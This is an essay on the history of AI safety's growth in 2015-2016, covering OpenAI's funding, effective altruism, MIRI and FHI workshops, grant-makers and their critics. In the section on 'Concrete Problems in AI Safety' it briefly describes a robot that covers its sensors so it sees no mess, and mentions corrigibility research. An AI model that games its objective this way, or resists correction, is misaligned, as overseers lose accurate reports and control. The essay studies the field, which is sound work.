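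OpenAI's importance to the growth of the field depends almost entirely on what one counts. The first row below uses Farquhar's estimates of safety spending. The other two compare OpenAI's money with the $11.2 million that donors had committed to the FLI programme before the AlphaGo paper appeared.

| What one counts | OpenAI | The rest | OpenAI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety work done in 2016 | about $0.3 million | about $6.3 million | 5% |
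| Commitments before AlphaGo, with OpenAI at what it eventually received | about $135 million | $11.2 million | 92% |
| Commitments before AlphaGo, with OpenAI at what it announced | $1 billion | $11.2 million | 99% |

If all of OpenAI counts as AI safety work, the growth of 2015 was mostly a few rich men's response to Google. Google's purchase of DeepMind would then matter a great deal, and Bostrom's book, FLI's grants and Good Ventures would be minor factors. AlphaGo would matter even less than it already does, because nearly all the money would predate it. If only OpenAI's safety researchers count, it adds about one person by the end of 2016, and its founders' motives make little difference to the totals.

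The narrow count, which includes only OpenAI's safety work, is better. Nobody includes all of DeepMind in the AI safety field, although its founders also worried about safety. Musk funded both OpenAI and FLI's grants, but most of OpenAI's work would have been ineligible for those grants, which excluded the ordinary goal of making AI more capable.

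## What did the growth of effective altruism add?

Musk, Tallinn and Thiel each decided for himself what to do with his fortune. Effective altruism added a few thousand people who wanted to give or work wherever they could do the most good. The movement grew quickly, but most of its members' money went to fighting poverty, and most of them joined too late to have contributed to the commitments of early 2015. It affected AI safety mainly through a small group of early members who had been talking to Holden Karnofsky since 2007.

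### The movement in numbers

Members of Giving What We Can, which launched in November 2009, pledge a tenth of their income to charity. Its sister organisation, 80,000 Hours, advises people on careers. Both became full-time organisations in 2012, and the name "effective altruism" became prominent in 2013, according to Open Philanthropy.

The membership figures below come from a blog post, *Recent linear growth at Giving What We Can* (2014), and from Giving What We Can's *Highlights from 2015*. The survey counts come from *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, by Hurford, Reese and colleagues, and from the volunteer group .impact, which ran the survey again in 2015. HuffPost reported the conference attendance. The last two rows give GiveWell's own count of the money its recommended charities received because of its advice. The 2013 and 2014 figures excluding Good Ventures follow from growth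 rates GiveWell published later.

| | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving What We Can members | 180 | 287 | 407 | about 530 (June) | 1,118 (June) | – |
| Effective altruists answering the survey | – | – | – | 813 | 2,352 | no survey |
| People at the main conference | – | – | 60 | – | over 400 | – |
| GiveWell's money moved, without Good Ventures | – | – | $8.1m | $13.4m | $39.7m | $41.6m |
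| GiveWell's money moved, with Good Ventures | $5.2m | $8.6m | $17.4m | $28.2m | $110.1m | – |

Every row of the table has a weakness. The membership figure counts pledges, which became easier to make. *The importance of GWWC cohort data* notes that people could join online from 2013 instead of posting a signed form, and that from late 2014 the pledge was no longer limited to fighting poverty. This raised the concern that new members would be less committed. Giving What We Can's *Giving Review 2014* found that at least 45 per cent of those who had joined before 2014 kept their pledge in 2014. Among members who recorded both their income and their gifts, the figure was 80 per cent, which the organisation treats as an upper limit.

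The survey reached whoever the organisers could find, so a rise in responses may only reflect better publicity. Hurford and Savoie compared 2,532 participants in 2015 with 1,837 in 2017 and found it hard to say whether the movement had shrunk. Their figure for 2015 doesn't match .impact's. The conferences were different kinds of event. The 2013 one took place in a house in California, and the 2015 one was at Google, with Musk among the speakers. Two more conferences were to follow in Oxford and Melbourne.

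GiveWell's figures do measure money, but that money went to its recommended charities, which work on global poverty and health. Good Ventures supplied almost two-thirds of the 2015 total. Excluding Good Ventures' donations, growth fell to 5 per cent in 2016, when spending on AI safety doubled.

The timing fits poorly with the view that the movement's growth caused the field's growth. Giving What We Can gained 107 members in 2011, 107 in 2012 and 120 in 2013. It then gained 223 in December 2014 and January 2015 alone, the two months around the Puerto Rico conference and Musk's gift, and these new members played no part in either event.

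### What ordinary donors gave

None of the surveys gives the share of effective altruists' money that went to AI safety. In 2015, .impact didn't ask how much people gave to each charity. McCormick, who analysed the causes people favoured in the 2017 survey, found that organisations concerned with the far future received less money than any other group in both 2015 and 2016. This may be partly because the survey form listed only two such organisations, of which MIRI was the more popular.

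Donation figures give a rough upper limit on the share of effective altruists' giving that went to MIRI. Respondents to the 2015 survey said they had given $6.77 million in 2014, and MIRI raised $1.24 million from all its donors that year. If all of MIRI's donors had been effective altruists, and the survey had captured all effective altruist giving, MIRI's share would have been 18 per cent. For 2015, Thomas (2017), in *EA Survey 2017 Series*, reports $6.6 million in donations, and MIRI raised $1.58 million, which gives a limit of 24 per cent. About a third of the people who gave that $6.6 million had not yet joined the movement in 2015.

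The true share was probably far lower, because the surveys missed many donors and MIRI had supporters outside the movement. MIRI's entire 2015 income makes up about 4 per cent of the total when added to the $39.7 million that GiveWell directed that year, excluding Good Ventures. This comparison understates the share, because many of GiveWell's donors would not have called themselves effective altruists. For 2016, the only evidence is the survey, in which the far future came last and respondents reported giving $9.8 million in total.

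A small share of the movement's money could still have been a lot for MIRI. In the 2014 survey, 77 people said they had given to MIRI, against 211 for the Against Malaria Foundation. The median respondent gave $450 to charity in 2013, but the mean was $8,906 because a few people gave very large sums. If those 77 people had each given MIRI the median amount, it would have received about $35,000. If they had each given the mean, it would have received nearly $690,000. How important effective altruists were to MIRI therefore depends on how much a few large donors gave it.

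Ordinary donors' giving can't explain much of the growth in 2015. Contributions to MIRI rose by about $0.34 million that year, while the whole field's spending rose by $1.53 million. FHI got only about a fifth of its income from private donors of any kind. Ordinary donors did help keep MIRI open when few foundations would fund the subject, and that support may have mattered more than their share of the later growth suggests.

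### Careers

The most common career plan among effective altruists in 2014 was to "earn to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate more. Of those who told Hurford and colleagues what career they were pursuing, 34 per cent planned to do this, 26 per cent planned to do research of any kind, and 14 per cent planned to work for a non-profit. At that time, the movement's career advice was at least as likely to lead someone to become a donor as an AI safety researcher.

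It also had little time to take effect. A student who read 80,000 Hours in 2012 and started a doctorate the following autumn would probably still have been working on it at the end of 2016. People who already had the right training could move into the field faster, and even a few of them would have mattered because the best-known technical groups employed only about a dozen people on safety.

The shortage of people was still obvious the next year. Dewey (2017), in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, told an effective altruism audience that Open Philanthropy wasn't sure where it would find people able to work on AI strategy. For technical work, he looked mainly to professors and doctoral students already in machine learning, and he was planning a fellowship for the students. His remarks suggest that the movement wasn't producing enough researchers.

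Effective altruism did help Open Philanthropy hire staff. Karnofsky wrote that the movement's growth had brought GiveWell and Open Philanthropy more attention, more donors and strong job candidates.

### Karnofsky changes his mind about the community

In 2007 Karnofsky met several people who would later be considered effective altruists, including Carl Shulman and Michael Vassar. They wrote mostly about rationality, on the blog Overcoming Bias and later on LessWrong, a forum started by Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. Karnofsky wasn't sure that altruism was central to them. They referred him to Nick Bostrom's five-page essay *Astronomical Waste*. *Astronomical Waste* argues that anyone who wants to maximise total welfare should concentrate on reducing existential risk, the risk that humanity will die out or permanently lose most of its potential. Karnofsky tried such arguments on friends, who found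 them crazy but hard to refute.

He liked these people and the way they argued, but he didn't trust their conclusions. They had achieved little that impressed him, seemed difficult to work with, and ran their organisations worse than most leaders do. Their projects were extremely ambitious, and they had almost no way to tell whether they were succeeding. He even counted his liking for them as a reason for doubt, because he suspected that he and they both overrated arguments put in a certain kind of language. He tried to become more like people who had visibly accomplished things.

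By 2016 he regarded the community as the closest thing Open Philanthropy had to a natural "peer group". He said it had become much more interested in altruism, and some of its organisations had lasted longer than he expected. Most of the causes that excited effective altruists, including farm animal welfare and biosecurity, had also done well by Open Philanthropy's own criteria. He had come to think that successful people were often too busy to consider unusual questions carefully, and that a good record in machine learning didn't mean someone had thought about the long-run future of AI.

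Because of this new trust, Karnofsky decided to give more weight to arguments that were getting attention from the relevant people in the community, and Open Philanthropy began to look for grants that would help the movement grow.

But one of the biggest reasons he gives for trusting the community more is that it had been right, or at least early, about AI. He also says that this greater trust made him more willing to believe its arguments about AI. He acknowledges that each change supported the other, so treating his respect for effective altruists as a separate cause of his interest in AI would be double counting. The agreement about causes has a similar problem, because some of the staff who applied Open Philanthropy's criteria were effective altruists themselves.

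In Open Philanthropy's May 2016 announcement, Karnofsky warned that the organisation might be in an "echo chamber", with its closest technical advisers and the effective altruism community reinforcing its view that AI mattered. He did not think the problem was fatal. Staff had consulted 25 AI researchers that spring, about three-quarters of them senior. Fewer were strongly sceptical than expected, and most seemed broadly supportive.

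These conversations are only a modest safeguard. Most of the researchers had spent little time on the question, and such people may well be agreeable to a foundation that is about to fund work on it. A few prominent researchers whom staff suspected of being highly sceptical declined to talk. The interviews did show that Open Philanthropy's plans would not meet general hostility, which was useful to know before making large grants, but they were much weaker evidence that its advisers were right.

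### Which came first?

Karnofsky's history suggests that concern about AI helped to create effective altruism. The people he met in 2007 were already worried about AI. He remembers charity being a rare topic on LessWrong until 2010, when the site published an article urging readers to give generously and effectively and held an essay contest on efficient charity.

Survey results support the same conclusion. In 2014, 31 per cent of the effective altruists who responded had first heard of the movement through LessWrong, more than twice as many as through friends. The organisers warned that this figure was probably too high, since they had advertised the survey on LessWrong but not on the websites of GiveWell or Giving What We Can. In 2015, when they distributed the survey more carefully, LessWrong was still the most common answer, at 20 per cent. *Effective Altruism Summit 2014* (2014), posted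 on LessWrong, invited readers to that summer's conference on the grounds that reducing existential risk was part of the movement "more than ever".

Effective altruism also grew out of the campaign against poverty, through GiveWell, Giving What We Can and the philosopher Peter Singer. That branch grew for reasons unrelated to AI, so it could have been an independent cause of the AI safety field's growth, but it gave its money mainly to malaria nets and deworming. The branch that cared about AI was built partly by people who already cared about AI. In that branch, effective altruism looks more like a mediator that passed on the influence of arguments Yudkowsky and Bostrom had been making for years. This is still a supply-side explanation, because those arguments were older than the deep-learning results of 2012.

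The rest of the movement seems to have followed the field's growth more than led it. In the 2014 and 2015 surveys, about 16 per cent of respondents thought effective altruists should put no resources into AI. McCormick found that by 2017, after Musk's gift, OpenAI and AlphaGo, that share had fallen to about 6 per cent. About 16 per cent put AI first that year, well behind the 41 per cent who put poverty first.

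In 2017, nearly 63 per cent of respondents near San Francisco rated AI a top or near-top priority, against 45 per cent elsewhere. Karnofsky had moved to the city in 2013, so the effective altruists he was most likely to meet may have cared more about AI than the movement as a whole did, although these figures don't measure the gap at the time he arrived.

### Critics of the field's origins

Some scholars attribute AI safety to its community and funders, and criticize it on those grounds. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace the effort to build artificial general intelligence to a family of ideologies whose initials form the acronym: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these ideologies have roots in twentieth-century eugenics and that wealthy supporters have made them influential.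 In their view, the people who want to build such machines and the people who fear them share this ideological background, and talk of future catastrophe distracts from the harm that existing systems do.

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) make the narrower claim that recruiting people and producing knowledge strengthen each other in the AI safety community. They study its web forums, career advice, forecasts, research and prize competitions. The field they describe is later and much richer, but Karnofsky's account of himself fits the pattern well. He met a community through its arguments, came to trust it partly because of them, and then helped pay for its growth.

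Gebru and Torres's larger theory fits the events of 2015 less well. It can explain why the same small circle helped to start both DeepMind and OpenAI. But Ozy Brennan, replying in *Asterisk*, a magazine close to effective altruism, objected that Gebru and Torres treat very different philosophies as one movement, and the donors' differing aims support this objection. Tallinn and Thiel both belonged to the circle, but Tallinn wanted AI made safe and Thiel wanted it sooner, so belonging to the circle doesn't predict what a person would fund. The theory also doesn't explain why most effective altruists gave to the poor, though Gebru and Torres could fairly answer that a few billionaires matter more than a thousand survey respondents.

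Even if the supply-side explanation is entirely correct, it doesn't settle whether AI safety deserved the money or show that Bostrom's argument fails, because a field can owe its existence to rich men and their friends and still be right about a danger. The field's origins do affect how much weight to give to agreement within it. If twenty people believe something because they read the same forum and depend on the same foundation, their agreement is much weaker evidence than that of twenty people who reached the view separately. Karnofsky's concern about an echo chamber is a milder version of the critics' complaint, and he raised it eight years before they published theirs.

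## Did MIRI and FHI train the people the new institutions hired?

MIRI and FHI did more to find the people the new institutions hired than to train them. The two institutes supplied some of the new researchers and a larger share of the grant-makers, and several of the people who worked for Holden Karnofsky on AI, or advised him about it, came from one of them. But most of these people already had their scientific training, and many were already worried about AI. This matters for supply-side explanations because years of preparation by the two institutes would have let the new institutions grow as soon as they had money for salaries.

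### Workshops, fellowships and posts

MIRI offered little research training before 2013. For years it had concentrated on outreach, through essays and a conference called the Singularity Summit. In MIRI's *2013 in Review*, its director, Luke Muehlhauser, describes a new series of research workshops meant to find people MIRI should hire, show its problems to more researchers, and make progress on them. Most workshops lasted a week. They began with a day or two of tutorials on questions such as how a program could trust a successor that reasons as it does, and participants then worked on those questions together.

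Thirty-five researchers came to MIRI's five workshops in 2013. Between June and December, 227 people sent serious applications. MIRI judged 60 of them promising, and 23 of those attended that year. The participants were almost all under 30. Fifteen had doctorates, nine of them in mathematics and four in computer science, and only three held a university post as assistant professor or above. Muehlhauser was pleased with the research and had found two people to hire, but less independent work followed than he had hoped.

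MIRI's *Research Workshops*, a list of participants, lists only one workshop for 2014, with nine people, none of them newcomers. In 2015 MIRI held six three-day workshops, which brought in forty people from outside its staff. That summer the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) also ran a three-week fellows programme for MIRI. When CFAR and MIRI repeated it in 2016, 14 people came, from undergraduates to assistant professors. According to MIRI's *2016 summer program recap*, the fellows spent four days on CFAR's reasoning exercises, two on a course about MIRI's research and three working on problems, with forecasting practice and career planning at the end. That same summer, MIRI and FHI held a 22-day colloquium that drew more than 50 people from 25 institutions, with about 15 attending on a typical day.

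FHI offered jobs rather than courses. Its early technical researchers were Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey. It also hired Owain Evans from MIT, who won $227,212 from FLI to develop algorithms that learn what people want even when those people behave irrationally. Jan Leike, who had just finished a doctorate in Australia, spent about six months at FHI in 2016. A job at FHI gave people much more time to develop than a short workshop did, but FHI had very few jobs to offer.

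The larger training programmes were partly a result of the field's growth, which limits how much of that growth they can explain. MIRI expanded its programmes after *Superintelligence* and the Puerto Rico conference, and attributes the rising interest to both. CFAR planned the 2015 fellows programme at short notice, and its organisers thought they could not have done so a year earlier, when AI risk was less respectable. The supply available for the growth of 2015 was therefore mainly the 35 people from 2013 and a few researchers at FHI.

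### The first safety staff

The table covers people who worked on AI safety, or directed money towards it, at five of the new institutions up to 2017. It also includes everyone else who co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a June 2016 paper that became the best-known statement of the field's technical questions.

| Institution | Person | Earlier tie to MIRI or FHI |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Shane Legg, co-founder | A prize from the Singularity Institute |
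| DeepMind | Laurent Orseau | No post; wrote a paper with FHI's Armstrong |
| DeepMind | Jan Leike | MIRI workshops in 2013 and 2015; a short FHI fellowship |
| DeepMind | Victoria Krakovna, also a co-founder of FLI | MIRI workshops in 2015 and 2016 |
| OpenAI | Dario Amodei | No post; had discussed MIRI's strategy with its staff |
| OpenAI | Paul Christiano | MIRI research associate; many workshops |
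| CHAI | Stuart Russell, founder | No post; MIRI research adviser from 2015 |
| CHAI | Dylan Hadfield-Menell, doctoral student | No post; MIRI events in summer 2016 |
| CHAI | Andrew Critch | MIRI research fellow from September 2015 |
| FLI | Max Tegmark, co-founder | No post; an indirect link through CFAR |
| Open Philanthropy | Nick Beckstead | FHI research fellow |
| Open Philanthropy | Daniel Dewey | FHI researcher; MIRI research associate |
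| Open Philanthropy | Luke Muehlhauser | MIRI executive director |
| Open Philanthropy | Howie Lempel | None |
| "Concrete Problems" | Jacob Steinhardt, Stanford | No post; a published discussion with MIRI |
| "Concrete Problems" | Chris Olah, Google Brain | None |
| "Concrete Problems" | John Schulman, OpenAI | None |
| "Concrete Problems" | Dan Mané, Google Brain | None |

Six of the 14 people at the five institutions had held a post or a formal association at MIRI or FHI. Three of the six went to Open Philanthropy, where their job was to judge and fund other people's research. The other three went to the companies and CHAI.

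Some of the remaining ties are too weak to explain a career. Russell was worried about AI long before MIRI made him an adviser, and he already had a professorship and students. Hadfield-Menell was studying at Berkeley before he spoke at the colloquium, and he attended a MIRI workshop in the month CHAI opened. Orseau had worked on closely related questions independently of MIRI. MIRI's 2013 review cites papers he co-wrote in 2011 and 2012 as earlier work on one of MIRI's research problems, how a reasoning program should treat itself as part of the physical world.

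OpenAI's founding researchers came almost entirely from mainstream machine learning. Ilya Sutskever came from Google, Andrej Karpathy from Stanford, Durk Kingma from Amsterdam, and Schulman from Berkeley. They had trained in ordinary doctoral programmes and company laboratories, and OpenAI hired them to build AI. Yet Schulman co-wrote "Concrete Problems" within six months of OpenAI's launch, which suggests that a strong machine-learning researcher could take up safety questions without years of preparation at MIRI or FHI.

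### From the institutes to the grant-makers

Daniel Dewey is the best example of someone who worked with MIRI and FHI before a new institution hired him. In 2011, before he joined FHI, he wrote a paper on how a machine could learn what to value. He was also a MIRI research associate, and in November 2013 he attended the workshop that MIRI held at FHI. He then helped FLI run its 2015 grants competition, and later that year Open Philanthropy hired him, at first on a trial basis. He became its programme officer for AI risk and helped decide how much money MIRI and FHI received.

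Nick Beckstead went to FHI as a philosopher after writing a doctorate at Rutgers on the moral importance of the far future. He joined Open Philanthropy in 2014, before it had made AI a priority, and also worked on scientific research there. In 2016 he led its investigations of MIRI and CFAR. Muehlhauser went from MIRI to a research job at GiveWell and later led Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, according to *Luke Muehlhauser*, by Natália, Crowley and David_Kristoffersson.

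The 2016 grant to MIRI is evidence that these men weren't just sending money to their old colleagues. Dewey spent about 100 hours studying MIRI's research, and he, Beckstead and Karnofsky then decided against giving it $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have closed most of its funding gap. They recommended $500,000 for one year, with what Open Philanthropy called "strong reservations". A member of MIRI's staff later wrote that it was surprising how far Dewey was from accepting MIRI's reasoning, since he had worked with MIRI before. His time at the institutes had evidently left him convinced that the problem mattered, but not that MIRI was solving it.

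Open Philanthropy made the grant partly because it thought MIRI would increase the supply of technical people interested in AI risk, mostly without taking them from the leading companies. It also credited MIRI with having "inspired, assisted, and/or incubated" others who were doing useful work. It gave CFAR $1,035,000 over two years, chiefly because CFAR's workshops seemed to lead talented people towards causes such as AI safety. In Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality General Support*, staff worried that CFAR might attract mainly people with no background in machine learning, the skill they thought the field most needed.

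### The people behind "Concrete Problems"

"Concrete Problems" described problems that engineers could study in existing kinds of machine-learning systems. In one example, a cleaning robot knocks over a vase because this lets it clean faster and nobody told it that vases matter. In another, a robot learns to cover its sensors so that it sees no mess. MIRI had been asking in much more abstract terms how an AI might pursue the wrong goal.

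Only one of the paper's six authors, Christiano, had a formal connection with MIRI. Four of them, Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, and Karnofsky had met the first three through GiveWell and effective altruism. They were therefore connected more through effective altruism and Open Philanthropy than through a training programme.

The same four people reviewed MIRI's papers as advisers to Open Philanthropy, which also had eight outside academics review them. The advisers generally did not believe that solving MIRI's main problems would be crucial to making AI safe. They compared the work they had reviewed to what a bright graduate student might do in one to three years without supervision. Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most favourable. MIRI had predicted that, without much longer discussions, the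 reviewers would be unimpressed whether or not its research was going well, so their verdict may be unfair. Even so, the verdict makes it hard to say that MIRI trained the "Concrete Problems" group.

MIRI's ideas spread more widely than its staff did. Open Philanthropy credited MIRI with writing about the value alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, when very few others were. Hadfield-Menell's talk at the 2016 colloquium was about corrigibility, meaning an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. MIRI's researchers and Armstrong had written an early paper titled "Corrigibility". Outside work also influenced MIRI. From August 2016 it held workshops for people with machine-learning backgrounds, and it gave "Concrete Problems" as one source of the questions they would work on.

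MIRI may also have put some researchers off. Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's writing style had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the value alignment problem, or afraid that working on it would associate them with MIRI. Nobody can count the people who stayed away for this reason, but any estimate of MIRI's effect on the supply of researchers should include them.

### Training or selection?

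Five of the six researchers MIRI hired in 2014 and 2015 had first attended one of its workshops, and the sixth, Jessica Taylor, had been working with MIRI in her spare time. The workshops may have trained those five, but a week of working together can also show an employer who is good without teaching anyone very much. Finding people to hire was the first aim Muehlhauser gave for the workshops.

The new staff had learned most of their science elsewhere. MIRI's *Final fundraiser day announcing our new team* (2015) gives their backgrounds. Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch had mathematics doctorates from Berkeley, Taylor had a master's in computer science from Stanford, and Scott Garrabrant was finishing a mathematics doctorate at UCLA. Critch had also helped found CFAR, so MIRI is unlikely to have needed a workshop to find him. The same was true outside MIRI. Leike was a doctoral student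 in Australia and Krakovna was one at Harvard when both attended a weekend workshop on decision theory in June 2015. They probably applied because they already cared about the subject, and Krakovna had by then helped found FLI.

Nate Soares is a better example of training. He was working at Google and did not know enough mathematics to attend a workshop. He worked through several textbooks from MIRI's published list of recommended courses, attended a workshop in December 2013, joined the staff, and was running MIRI by 2015. MIRI gave him a reading list and a reason to use it, but he taught himself from books that anyone could buy.

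People who were at the 2015 fellows programme disagreed about its effects. One participant doubted that anybody had gained new skills there, and thought the fellows had learned about new ideas, become convinced of various claims and made friends, which was more than enough to explain why MIRI hired some of them. Soares, who had called the programme a resounding success, replied that he did not claim to have improved the typical fellow, but thought the programme had changed a few people drastically and led to at least one hire that would not have happened otherwise. MIRI gained one full-time and two part-time researchers from the programme.

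These accounts are compatible. If these people lacked only conviction and contacts, supplying those could add a researcher to the field just as teaching mathematics could. But it is hard to know who would have joined the field anyway. CFAR drew up a measure of participants' usefulness before and after its workshops but found it too cumbersome to use regularly. A better test would compare the 23 promising applicants who attended in 2013 with the 37 who did not, since MIRI had judged both groups able. If similar proportions of each group were working on AI safety by 2016, the workshops would have made little difference.

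### People drawn in by grants

FLI's grants also help show how much preparation people needed, because they were open to researchers who had never met anyone at MIRI or FHI. According to MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers*, MIRI won $250,000 for its own research and $49,310 for AI Impacts, and one of its collaborators won $36,750. Together with Evans's grant and the $1.5 million for Bostrom's centre, which FHI shared with Cambridge, these five grants came to about $2.06 million, or roughly 30 per cent of the money awarded. Most of the other 32 grants went to university researchers.

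The best evidence that money could bring in people whom no pipeline had prepared comes from Open Philanthropy's April 2017 review, which credited the programme with nine promising projects, nearly a quarter of the total. The review doesn't name the projects, though, and some of the people behind them may have had earlier ties to the field. Two other grants, to CFAR and SPARC, paid for the pipeline itself. *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* records that CFAR received $111,757 for a workshop for 45 AI students. SPARC was a summer programme for mathematically gifted teenagers, who were too young to affect the field by 2016.

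Tom Dietterich, one of the doubters of 2014, already had a long career in machine learning, and neither MIRI nor FHI had trained him. In May 2016, his colleague Alan Fern presented their FLI-funded work on unforeseen situations at the MIRI–FHI colloquium. The project was close to ordinary machine-learning research, so it is hard to say whether the grant turned Dietterich towards safety or helped him do work he would have found interesting anyway.

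The grants were small, which makes a large change of direction less likely. Many of the projects ran for three years on about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would have expected a single graduate student to cost. That could pay for part of a student's time on a new question, but not for a team. FLI counted 43 peer-reviewed papers from the programme and 87 workshops that grant winners had organised or joined, but these counts don't separate new work from old.

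Expert judgement mattered as well as money. Amodei, who sat on FLI's review panel, argued for 11 proposals that seemed likely to be rejected in the first round. Ten advanced, and four eventually received grants. Open Philanthropy thought all ten would probably have been rejected without him. He had learned to judge such proposals through his machine-learning research and long conversations with people worried about AI, not at MIRI or FHI.

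### Who was hired, and how many

The pipeline explains well who got the jobs. Of the dozen or so safety researchers at the four best-known technical groups at the end of 2016, at least six had attended a MIRI workshop before starting those jobs: Fallenstein, LaVictoire, Critch and Garrabrant at MIRI, and Leike and Krakovna at DeepMind.

The supply-side explanation is much worse at explaining how much the field grew. In the summer of 2015 MIRI published several plans for growth and let the amount it raised in its fundraiser determine which one it followed. It raised $632,011, its largest total to that date, and went ahead with faster hiring. MIRI knew from its workshops whom it wanted to hire, and the donations determined how many it could afford. One defender of the fellows programme wrote that several more participants were willing to take jobs and deserved them, but MIRI lacked the money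 and staff to hire them.

The same writer had heard from successful AI companies that wanted safety teams but could not find skilled people for them. These well-funded companies had vacancies even though MIRI had more candidates than it could pay, apparently because MIRI and the companies wanted different people. MIRI's workshops had attracted mostly mathematicians, and the companies needed machine learning specialists. Leike and Krakovna could move to DeepMind because they had learned relevant skills in their doctorates.

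Moves like theirs also make the growth look larger than it was. In the estimates that AI Impacts republished, Seb Farquhar described researchers leaving MIRI, FLI and FHI for DeepMind and OpenAI. He did not name them, but Leike, Krakovna and Christiano fit his description. He estimated that a lightly paid researcher at a non-profit might cost ten times as much at a company while doing no more work. At his figure of $300,000 per company researcher, each such move would add about $270,000 to the field's measured spending. If two of the three researchers behind the companies' $0.90 million increase in 2016 came this way, $0.54 million of it would reflect higher costs rather than additional people.

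This correction would not apply to a full-time MIRI fellow. Open Philanthropy estimated that $1.5 million a year would let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. That is $250,000 to $375,000 each, about what Farquhar assumed a researcher would cost a company. He also allowed that a researcher might achieve ten times as much at DeepMind as elsewhere, which would justify the extra spending.

MIRI and FHI did more to enlarge the field through the people who organised it. CFAR, which MIRI had helped to start, appears to have played a significant part in FLI's founding. Open Philanthropy concluded this from talks with CFAR and comments by Tegmark, so the evidence is the memories of people with some interest in the story. Dewey then helped FLI distribute Musk's money. At Open Philanthropy, staff time was scarcer than funds, so a programme officer who already understood the subject could save months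 of preparation. Without Dewey and Beckstead, the foundation would have had just as much money to give, but it would probably have made some of its 2016 grants later.

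## How could supply-side causes be told apart from a response to capability shocks?

Between 2010 and 2015, technology fortunes grew, Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, effective altruism gained a name and a few thousand members, and MIRI began its workshops. Over the same years, AI programs became much better at recognising pictures, transcribing speech and playing games. AI safety grew after all of these changes, so we can't tell from its growth alone which of them mattered.

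### Six decisions and six causes

Regression, the usual statistical method for separating causes that rise together, can't do much here because it needs many cases in which the causes vary separately. The growth of 2015 and 2016 consisted mainly of about six large decisions: Musk's gift, the founding of OpenAI, the Leverhulme Centre, CHAI, Open Philanthropy's AI programme and DeepMind's safety team. The rival explanations also involve six separate causes, so a regression would have to estimate six effects and a starting level from six observations, and infinitely many sets of estimates would fit perfectly.

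Counting all fifty or so organisations with a safety programme would add little evidence. Most were university teams with one grant, and FLI chose 37 winners in a single competition. The large decisions weren't independent either, since Musk paid for two of them and Open Philanthropy followed FLI's competition closely before making its own plans. The causes also hardly vary from case to case, because deep learning and Bostrom's book both predated every donor's decision in 2015.

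More cases would not necessarily solve the problem. Nobody can observe the same case both with and without the cause. This is the fundamental problem of causal inference, and according to *A p-value for Process Tracing and other N=1 Studies* (2023), it is not about how many cases a researcher has. Additional institutions help only if they give some idea of what would have happened to AI safety without the money, or without the AI results.

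Four other kinds of evidence can help with this. The table gives what each explanation predicts.

| Test | If money, people and arguments caused the growth | If capability shocks caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Commitments follow new wealth, new arguments or a donor's own schedule | Commitments follow AI results, and people with inside knowledge commit first |
| Scarcity | Donors have money ready and must search for projects | Researchers want to do safety work before donors will pay for it |
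| Process tracing | Donors' letters and notes give arguments, contacts or spare funds as reasons | Letters and notes show people expecting powerful AI sooner after a particular result |
| Comparison cases | New money produces growth without any new AI result | AI results produce growth even when money is falling |

### Timing

A cause has to come early enough for people to act on it, and how early depends on who is acting. GiveWell made its first AI grant 19 months after starting its investigation in January 2014. FLI turned Musk's gift into awards in less than six months. Musk made that gift about three years after his lunch with Demis Hassabis. Known delays like these are a better guide than a delay chosen afterwards to fit a favoured cause.

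Open Philanthropy made its CHAI grant in August 2016, nineteen months after the Puerto Rico conference of January 2015. If the AlphaGo paper in *Nature* had prompted the grant, the foundation would have gone from first becoming alarmed to making its largest AI commitment in about seven months, much faster than it had moved before. This doesn't rule out AlphaGo as the cause, because Open Philanthropy already knew the field by 2016 and could move faster.

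Donors with inside knowledge could have learned of some advances before the public did, but the history of DeepMind's early investors gives little support to the idea that private news from the company drove donations. Tallinn and Thiel gave before DeepMind had results to show, Thiel then stopped, and Musk's worry began with an argument. A dated letter in which one of them described a demonstration and then said he expected powerful AI sooner would make the idea much more plausible. The closest example in the OpenAI emails is from February 2016, after OpenAI had opened.

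Timing also counts against some supply-side explanations. Moskovitz and Tuna pledged to give away their fortune in 2010, but it produced no AI grant until 2015, so wealth alone was not the trigger. The book, its reception, the conference and the open letter came at the right time, between July 2014 and January 2015, but they also followed two years of deep-learning results and Google's purchase of DeepMind. Timing can rule out AlphaGo as a cause of the 2015 commitments, but it can't separate the effect of the July 2014 book from that of the AI results of 2012 to 2014.

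### Which was scarcer, money or projects?

If funding grew before the supply of willing researchers, donors should have had trouble finding projects, whereas if the researchers came first, good proposals should have gone unfunded. There seems to be evidence of both. In 2016, Open Philanthropy knew of few grants it could make quickly, yet FLI's applicants had asked for about fourteen times the cost of the proposals its panel judged strongest.

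People in the field disagreed about this at the time. Six days after Open Philanthropy made AI a major priority, Gaensbauer (2016) guessed in *Room For More Funding In AI Safety Is Highly Uncertain* that the organisations he knew of could have used between $10 million and $25 million that year. Farquhar later estimated that the field spent $6.56 million, between a quarter and two-thirds of that. MIRI was budgeting about $1.8 million a year, although its director, Nate Soares, had drawn up plans to spend up to $6 million.

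Gaensbauer also thought FLI could easily have given away more than twice as much as it had. A reader objected that Open Philanthropy had seen only about $6 million of grants worth making, and would have given more if it had seen more. GiveWell's account of the grant supports this objection, since the money covered every proposal the panel judged strongest.

Gaensbauer asked how much money organisations could use, while the reader asked how much a careful donor would want to give them. The answers were far apart for MIRI, which had plans for several million dollars more. Open Philanthropy had the money but gave only $500,000 because it had strong reservations about MIRI's research, which a larger fortune would not have removed.

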